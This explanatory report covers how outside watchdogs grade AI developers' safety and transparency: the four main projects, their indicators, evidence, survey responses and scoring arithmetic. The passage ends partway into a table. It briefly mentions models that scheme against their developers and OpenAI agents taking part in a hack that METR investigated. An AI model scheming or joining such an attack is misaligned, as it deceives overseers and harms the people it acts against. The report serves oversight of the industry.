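# How independent watchdogs rate AI developers and revise their assessments

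## The organizations that grade AI developers

In this report, a "watchdog" is any group or person outside the AI companies that publishes grades or scores of them. Four projects have done most of the work of grading how safely or openly the companies behind the most capable AI models behave. Researchers at Stanford University and a few other universities began the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, ran the website AI Lab Watch from April 2024 until September 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has rated companies' risk management since October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024.

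A watchdog grades the company, mostly from documents. Its grades are easily confused with the results of capability benchmarks and government tests, which evaluate models. A capability benchmark is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. A model can top every benchmark even if its developer publishes nothing about risk. In a government test, government employees run their own experiments on a model, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Governments also have powers that no watchdog has. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended within days of its release in June 2026.

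In a contracted audit, the company hires the auditor and opens its records on agreed terms. A 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much inside access can matter. METR investigated after OpenAI agents took part in a hack known as the Hugging Face incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR worked through about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and spent roughly $400,000 on AI help to read them. Watchdogs grade companies without comparable access. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) accordingly warned business customers that the Index's grades do not certify how safely a given model performs in use.

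Ratings overlap somewhat with benchmarks and outside testing. The AI Safety Index counts benchmark results toward one of its six domains, and in another it gives companies credit for letting outsiders test a model before release. A rating therefore depends partly on these other checks, and gaps in them carry over to the rating.

### The terms

An indicator is one item on which a watchdog grades a company; some watchdogs call it a criterion. One of SaferAI's indicators is whether the company has named an owner for every key risk it tracks.

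A rubric is a written set of rules for what evidence earns what score. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple one, in which a company gets two points for each recommended practice its policy meets, one for each it may meet, and none for each it fails to meet.

An indicator's weight is its share of the total score. In a table of SaferAI-style criteria from the Future of Life Institute (2025), risk governance makes up 25% of the total, decision-making makes up 25% of risk governance, and the item on risk owners makes up 25% of decision-making, so that item's weight is about 1.6%. The developer xAI scored 75% on the item, which added roughly 1.2 percentage points to its overall result.

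An edition is one dated release of a rating, with its own evidence and method. The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index has 37 indicators. Of these, 35 come from the Winter 2025 edition, and two new ones cover serious safety incidents and military use. The evidence cut-off, the date after which new information no longer counts, was June 3, 2026. The grades came out in July, but a policy that a company published in mid-June could not improve its grade until the next edition.

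A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared six companies in the autumn of 2023, only Anthropic had published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

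### Why outsiders grade at all

When the ratings began, most of the companies' safety commitments were voluntary. Nine of the ten companies in the first Transparency Index had told the Biden administration that they intended to manage the risks of AI, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). On October 27, 2023, the British government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six companies released their own safety policies the same day at its request.

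Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, fifteen researchers in all, compared the two in a spreadsheet that readers could open and change. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the possible points, and Meta lowest, with 48%. The researchers acknowledged that it was a rapid review, but it has most of the parts of the later ratings. One of the researchers, Stein-Perlman, launched AI Lab Watch about six months later.

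In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Sixteen companies promised to adopt, by February 10, 2025, policies for evaluating severe risks. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), an American nonprofit, judged that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

Outside organizations have to check AI developers because the companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to release. In 2023, Rishi Bommasani, a founder of the Transparency Index, pointed to OpenAI's open refusal to describe most aspects of GPT-4. Nearly three years later, the Future of Life Institute still could not grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish it. The Institute also says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume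 official reports are truthful.

If companies supply the evidence, a good grade might only reflect good publicity. The Stanford group avoided this problem by grading disclosure itself. If a thorough search finds nothing on an indicator, the company has not been transparent about it, and the low score is correct whatever the company does internally. Watchdogs that want to grade safety can't use this solution. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, a problem that seems permanent for anyone grading from outside.

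Laws regulating AI developers were also missing. In October 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. A year later, when SaferAI released its first ratings, California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments made such assessments themselves.

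Regulation has since narrowed this gap. Companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws.

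The California law probably won't make the watchdogs redundant soon. It holds a company to a text that the company wrote and can rewrite, so somebody still has to judge whether the text is any good and whether the company has weakened it. The 2026 AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting substitute.

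Stelling and colleagues also make a more hopeful case for grading. When one company commits to a step such as outside audits, a published comparison makes it harder for its rivals to call that step impractical. A company can see from detailed scores exactly which items it failed, and regulators, investors and business customers can use the scores too. To show how much companies could improve, the SaferAI team calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of its peers on every indicator. The peer ceiling was 51%, while the median company scored 18%.

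Their remaining argument is that companies may improve to protect their reputations, since a bad grade can lose them staff or goodwill. Stanford HAI, writing about the 2025 Transparency Index, concluded that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. That casts some doubt on the idea that public scores improve a whole industry, though they may still influence particular companies.

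### The four main projects

The projects differ most in what they measure. The Transparency Index grades only disclosure. Its 100 indicators cover the data and labor that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company that discloses that it pays its workers less than a living wage still gets the point for disclosing it. Bommasani and Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, brought the first team together from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, call the index annual, but its three editions date from October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists 13 companies for the latest edition and an advisory board of five outside academics and practitioners.

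Meta's results from the autumn of 2023 show how much a rating depends on what is being assessed. Meta came first of ten companies in the Transparency Index, with 54 points out of 100, and last of six in the rapid review of safety policies. Both results are consistent with its decision to let anyone download its Llama 2 model for free. Releasing a model this way tends to go with openness about how it works, but it also makes it hard to protect the model from theft or to watch for misuse, and those were the sections where the reviewers marked Meta down.

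For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman collected actions that companies could take to make an AI disaster less likely, grouped them into categories, and scored seven companies on public information about what they were doing. In the last version, no company scored above 8% on preparing for models that scheme (pretend to be well-behaved while working against their developers), or above 5% on protecting models from the most capable state hackers. The best score for publishing and supporting safety research was 70%. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* announced a scorecard rebuilt from scratch. In it, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't feel great about the scorecard's numbers: "I mostly see it as a collection of information." Readers on the forum where he posted the announcement asked why the site had so many numbers if he felt that way. He replied that they contained real information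 and that he knew of no better design. The site is still online, but he stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

SaferAI has a narrower focus. Its staff compare companies' written commitments with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the first round, in October 2024, they graded six companies on a scale of 0 to 5. Anthropic led with 2.2, and xAI got 0 because, Campos said, it had published almost nothing on the subject. For the next round, in July 2025, they switched to 65 criteria scored as percentages, where 0% means that a company's framework doesn't mention the practice at all, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The later study by Stelling and colleagues extended the method to twelve companies, with scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere. Updates have no fixed timetable,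 and the most recent dates from July 2026.

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four, and the press covers it widely. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather the evidence, and a panel of outside experts gives the grades. The Future of Life Institute (2024) started with six companies. The fourth edition covers nine, in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
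- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The best overall grade in July 2026 was Anthropic's C+, and xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Institute describes the Index as biannual, and since the second edition it has kept to a July and December rhythm. (Its own Future of Life Institute web page dates the first edition to November 2024, a month before the usual date.)

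| Project | Who runs it | Began | Question behind the grade | How often | Latest, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academics at Stanford and other US universities | October 2023 | What does the company disclose about its models? | Annual in name; three editions | December 2025, 13 companies |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | Is the company doing what would make an AI catastrophe less likely? | Updated as news came in; one full rebuild | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
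| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024 | Does the company's written risk management match that of established high-risk industries? | Irregular | July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with an expert panel | December 2024 | How responsibly does the company develop and deploy AI? | Twice a year | July 2026, nine companies |

Some of these four assessments share sources. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own panel does the scoring. For safety research, it builds on Stein-Perlman's list of publications, which it has had to extend itself since he stopped. If the Index and SaferAI agree that a framework is weak, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

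### Trackers and newer graders

Other groups follow what companies do without running a regular scorecard. The best known is the Midas Project, which describes its work as monitoring, investigating and reporting on the leading AI companies. It has given grades at least once, in its tracker of the Seoul promises, which graded all sixteen signatories. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six signatories received Fs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' frameworks, for instance on when they would halt development, but gives no scores. Stein-Perlman had a second site, AI Safety Claims, which examined companies' claims about the safety of their models. It was also last updated in September 2025.

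In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority risk-management practices. According to eWeek, the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and the group called for better documentation and controls, including after a model's release.

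## What gets graded, and where the evidence comes from

A watchdog must first choose which companies to grade, which documents to read and a cutoff date for the evidence. These choices affect the results a lot. Mistral doesn't appear in Stelling and colleagues' ranking of twelve safety frameworks because it hadn't published one at the time. The Future of Life Institute, which picks companies by other rules, gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks in July 2026.

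### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, step by step

The Institute's staff started with the April 11, 2026 rankings from Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers and vote for the better one. They also used Arena's older rankings to see which companies had stayed near the top. They then considered whether each company was still investing in new frontier models (the most capable ones), and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI.

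DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten on April 11, but the staff kept it in the Index for one more edition because it was still investing in research toward superintelligence. It released its V4 model after the selection date. Mistral, which came last, was new to the Index and is the only European company in it, so it was probably included under the regional rule.

Earlier editions used different rules. The first, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered companies that Future of Life Institute staff expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025. For the second, the institute required a released model that did well on public benchmarks. This excluded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build artificial general intelligence but had not released a frontier model. The rule is practical because there would be little to read about such a company, but it also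 lets a developer avoid a grade by not releasing its models.

Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, nine about current harms and six about risk assessment. Safety frameworks, existential safety and governance have four each. The staff consider the available evidence as well as importance when they choose indicators. For the second edition, one of their five selection criteria was that enough public evidence existed, and for the first they left out precautions where they could find no conclusive evidence of differences between companies. The indicators therefore cover things that outsiders can compare, and may leave out some of the things that matter most for safety.

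The evidence came from desk research and a survey. For the desk research, the staff read the companies' published system cards (documents released with a model that describe its abilities, tests and limits), research papers, policies and blog posts. They also used interviews with company leaders, testimony to governments, other groups' benchmark results and press reports. They preferred a company's own documents to secondhand accounts, but relied on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

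On April 20 the Institute's staff emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, meaning how employees can report problems and what protects them if they do. The rest cover outside testing before a model's release, the company's internal use of its own models, and its safety practices and teams. In this edition the staff also asked about each outside tester's financial and other ties to the company. The Institute publishes the replies in full.

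The staff sorted all this into grading sheets, which set out each company's record on every indicator, with links to the sources. For context, they added short summaries of the relevant Chinese regulations, the EU's Code of Practice and the new state laws in the US, but the reviewers did not have to grade by them. On June 3 the staff stopped collecting evidence and sent the sheets to the seven reviewers.

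### Who answers the survey

Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered every earlier survey since the first edition.

| Edition | Companies graded | Indicators | Evidence cut-off | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | November 27, 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI |
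| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | June 24, 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | November 8, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | June 3, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the rising participation "shows that they care." Participation has grown since 2024, when OpenAI declined to take part and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the staff to material they had already published, but most of the growth came in 2025. The same number of companies replied in July 2026 as in December 2025, and the share fell slightly because the Index had added a company. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the December 2025 results, also slightly overstates the change. It describes five leading companies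 as taking part "for the first time", but OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had all answered the July 2025 survey.

Companies may have reasons to reply to the survey other than caring about safety. The Future of Life Institute cut the survey from 85 questions in the first version to 34 in the second, which must have made it much less work. Replying also helps a company's grade. In the first edition, a company that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. Since the second edition, replying has been a separate indicator, and the Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows reviewers which companies replied.

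It is hard to tell how much answering the survey affects a company's grade. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI stopped answering and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D, while Meta started answering and its grade rose from D- to D+. But the survey is one of ten indicators in that domain, and reviewers can weigh them however they like, so other factors may explain both changes.

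### What the cut-off date leaves out

AI companies release models so often that even a short gap between the evidence cut-off and publication matters. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on November 8 and published on December 2. Between those dates, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models, so the grades did not cover the newest model from any of the four top-ranked companies. This probably matters more for benchmark results, which are specific to a model, than for something like a whistleblowing policy.

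The gap was longer for the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues graded each company on its flagship model as of May 2025 and published in December, so OpenAI's score is based on its disclosures about o3, and xAI's on its disclosures about Grok 3.

Policies go out of date too. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in the study by Stelling and colleagues, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and the AI Safety Index later urged the company to reverse that version's retreat from its earlier pause commitments. Treating the 34% as a grade for Anthropic's current policy could therefore be badly misleading.

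### One document, or a report from the company

SaferAI uses much less evidence than the Institute. Its researchers read only the published safety frameworks, partly so that companies that publish a lot of other material don't have an advantage. The twelve frameworks came to more than 100 pages. The researchers made 780 judgments, one for each company on each criterion, and gave a quotation and a reason for every judgment.

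This approach also determines which companies get a score. Stelling and colleagues covered only the companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at the Seoul summit in 2024. Six others had signed without publishing one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. The median score of 18% therefore excludes companies without a published framework, and a median for the whole industry would presumably be lower.

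Grading companies only on their frameworks can change their order. Meta scored 21% in the study and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit promises about modeling risks and about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also count work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI's ranking is therefore more useful for finding out what a company has committed to do, though one of the others is probably better for finding out what it has done so far.

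The Transparency Index asks companies to write the evidence themselves. In April 2025 it asked 23 developers for a report covering all 100 indicators, due in four weeks, or six on request. The seven that agreed, down from fourteen the year before, were IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The Index then produced its own reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney. It searched company websites, code repositories, model documentation, research papers and regulatory filings, and used an AI agent to search as well.

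Wan and colleagues say that the other ten companies got no score, but they name only nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never responded, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses. The last excuse looks weak, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

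A company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and three companies earned roughly half their points from it. If the Stanford team writes the report instead, the company gets credit only for what the team can find. As one would expect, the top three scorers in 2025 had all written their own reports, while the team had written those of the bottom three.

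Some of that difference may come from the companies rather than the procedure, since a company that likes being open is more likely to agree to write a report. And submitting a report doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI submitted one and Anthropic did not, but Anthropic earned nearly every point that OpenAI earned and several more. OpenAI was ahead on only two indicators: rewards for people who find flaws in its AI, and how long it keeps data.

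Other groups work from documents alone. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), two researchers at the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 companies document the effects of their models after release.

### Checking the promises to the White House

A watchdog can also take its list of companies and its indicators from promises companies have already made. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to protect unreleased models from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no way to check whether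 they did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They split the text of the eight commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts and used each as a yes-or-no indicator. A company got a point if something it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. It got nothing if the researchers found too little evidence or none. They did not count press reports, leaks or analysis by outsiders.

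The wording of the promises made them hard to grade. One excerpt commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams." The researchers required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection passed. Two people scored every indicator independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, which the whole group then settled.

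The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen months. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

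Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, with an average of 17%. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, and none got full marks. The next weakest area was reporting by third parties, where the average was 34% and half of the companies got zero. That result surprised the researchers, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise those rewards.

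The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them. Many companies got these points automatically because they make no audio or image models, which raised the average. Among the seven companies that do, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

These percentages don't measure how many promises the companies kept, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled the other seven in private and still scored badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence. Their scoring was lenient in places. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting child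 sexual exploitation.

### What outsiders cannot see

The evidence described so far depends on what companies disclose, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. The security of model weights is probably the clearest example. If thieves or a hostile government copied a dangerous model, the developer's other safeguards would no longer protect anyone, so any full safety assessment should cover weight security. The Future of Life Institute cannot grade it because companies publish too little information. The institute's first survey had a section on cybersecurity, but most companies gave no substantive answers to that survey, and the 2026 survey has no such section.

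The 2026 edition looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could carefully test whether its model can break into other people's computers and still guard its own computers poorly.

The other watchdogs grade some aspect of security, but none of them can inspect the security itself. Stelling and colleagues score the security measures that a framework promises. Wan and colleagues have one indicator for whether a company discloses its measures against theft. Wang and colleagues look for published signs of security practices for the weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider threat program. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access.

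Under Wang and colleagues' rubric, a company that does all three of these things well but publishes nothing about them scores zero out of three, while one that publishes a page describing all three and then neglects them scores three. The first company might have a good reason for its silence, because details of its defenses could help an attacker. But for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so others could probably say more without much danger.

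Nobody can be certain which companies are in the careful company's position, since their good practices would be secret. The Chinese companies are plausibly in a milder version of it. In its July 2025 edition, the Institute conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower their scores. The method rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and companies already subject to China's rules on generative AI have less incentive to write their own policies. The grading sheets include summaries of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, and these seem to have had some effect. The Institute says that the 2026 ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published frameworks, largely reflect the regulations they operate under.

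In its survey reply for the first edition, Zhipu AI reported that it used watermarks, but it did not seem to document them on its website. The Institute would have missed them if it had relied on the website instead of asking, but it had no way to check the company's answer.

There is better evidence of companies promising more than they do. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results normally appear. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so a company can get full credit for a promise it has broken, though xAI still scored only 16% overall. Stelling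 and colleagues also worry that public grading could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputations.

Even a promise that a company keeps may do little for safety. SaferAI's criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for having a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model passes, or for committing to outside audits even if it hires auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. To rule this out, the researchers would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

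Evidence from outside the company can sometimes help. The Institute's 2026 reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but they had evidence that Meta was enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Institute told Meta to bring its culture into line with its policy. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports of that kind for fairness, so that each company would control its own score through what it chose to publish. The Institute's approach catches more problems, but only where an employee has talked or a reporter has investigated, so companies that get little press attention probably get better ratings than they should.

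## How evidence becomes a score

The four main projects use three kinds of rule to turn evidence into a number or a letter. The Transparency Index counts yes-or-no items, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch add up weighted percentages, and the AI Safety Index averages letter grades from a panel. All three rules, even the simple count, involve choices about what matters most.

### Counting disclosures

The Transparency Index has the simplest rule. A company gets one point or none on each of 100 indicators, and the points add up to its score:

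```
Score = x1 + x2 + ... + x100     (each x is 0 or 1)
```

In 2025 IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was about 41.

A topic with more indicators counts for more in the Index, even though nobody had to set weights. Wan and colleagues wrote 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people get and use it. Twelve of the 100 cover how the company acquired its training data, so that subject makes up 12% of the score. Protection against theft of the model and the water used in the final training run have one indicator each, so disclosing either one earns a company the same credit.

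That would be a strange result for a safety rating, but it is easier to defend in an index of openness, since the journalists, customers and policymakers who read it want different facts. The total also has a plain meaning, unlike the other projects' totals. IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed enough on 95 of the 100 items. The drawback is that a company that discloses almost enough for a point gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

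### Weighted percentages

SaferAI gives partial credit. Stelling and colleagues score a safety framework on each of 65 criteria at one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it partially addresses it, 50% if it moderately addresses it, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The levels are closer together at the ends because the researchers think distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing levels in the middle.

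A company also gets less credit for writing "we may consider" than "we will", since outsiders can't hold it to the first. Some criteria offer two ways to earn credit. For example, a company whose own evaluations are weak can still get full marks if it has outsiders run good ones.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

```
Score = w1*s1 + w2*s2 + ... + w65*s65     (the weights w add up to 1)
```

Here s is the company's score on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight. SaferAI sets the weights in layers, based on its own judgment of importance. In a July 2025 version of the table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), risk identification makes up 25% of the total, classifying known risks makes up 40% of risk identification, and covering the risks in the research literature makes up 50% of classifying known risks. The last item therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the total.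 A company that moves up one level on it, from 25% to 50%, gains 1.25 points overall.

At the top layer there are four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The overall score is simply their average. For Anthropic:

```
(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 137 / 4 = 34.25, or 34%
```

The overall peer ceiling is likewise the average of the ceilings for the four dimensions:

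```
(47 + 28 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 204 / 4 = 51%
```

The ceilings for the separate dimensions are more informative than the 51%. In risk governance, the ceiling is 75%, but the best single company, Anthropic, scores 49%, so good commitments are scattered across companies. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it has exceeded that level. The ceiling there is only 28%, which OpenAI already scores. Apart from rounding, OpenAI couldn't raise its score by copying its rivals and would have to write something that no company has written yet.

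AI Lab Watch used the same kind of weighted sum, but Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, the scores and the weights himself. The archived scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025), current to July 13 of that year, has seven categories:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 1% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
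| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 5% |

Anthropic's total comes from this sum:

```
0.27*44 + 0.21*3 + 0.14*68 + 0.12*12 + 0.12*3 + 0.08*35 + 0.06*14 = 27.47
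```

Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important it was for safety and how much his criteria could reveal about it. The 12% weight for extreme security may therefore greatly understate how important he thought it was, if he also thought public information about it was poor. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls."

Risk assessment and safety research together have 41% of the weight on AI Lab Watch, but they account for 21.4 of Anthropic's 27.5 points, or 78%, because its scores in most other categories are close to zero. In practice, the overall ranking mostly reflects those two categories.

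### Letters from a panel

In the AI Safety Index, each reviewer reads the evidence on a domain and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain, without scoring individual indicators. The Future of Life Institute doesn't fix weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could grade governance mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure. The Institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts this freedom and keeping the grades consistent.

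The letters then become numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Two rounds of averaging follow:

```
Domain score  = sum of reviewers' grades / number of reviewers who graded the domain
Overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6
```

Each of the seven reviewers grades only the domains that suit their expertise. Their grades are then averaged, which hides how much they disagree. Two Cs produce the same result as a B and a D, and readers can't tell which happened because the individual grades are confidential.

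These are the results for Summer 2026:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
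| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain as they like, but the six domains always count equally. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted them evenly within each domain, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4.2% of the total score and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. In the Transparency Index, by contrast, all indicators count equally, so ten always count two and a half times as much as four.

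The choice of domains matters for the overall letter as well. Existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry, and the Institute includes it even though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Without it, Anthropic's average would be somewhere between 2.85 and 2.93, which is a B-. (The exact figure depends on the unrounded score behind its D+.)

### Where one letter ends and the next begins

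The Future of Life Institute needs a rounding rule because averages rarely match a letter grade's value exactly. Its web page for the 2026 edition lists values only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and omits grades such as C+. The full report gives the finer scale but doesn't explain how a score between two values is graded. It calls the values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company must reach a letter's value to get that letter.

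The published overall grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 was just below the 2.7 for a B- and became a C+, and OpenAI's 2.28 was just below the 2.3 for a C+ and became a C. The other seven grades also fit, as do all eight in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), from December, and all seven in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

The Institute seems to round the domain letters down too. For all nine companies in 2026, the average of the printed letters is lower than the published score. Anthropic's six letters, for example, average 2.55, while its score is 2.66. Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have put some averages above the published score and others below it.

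The last column of the next table is a calculation from the published scores. The Institute did not award these grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | If rounded to the nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
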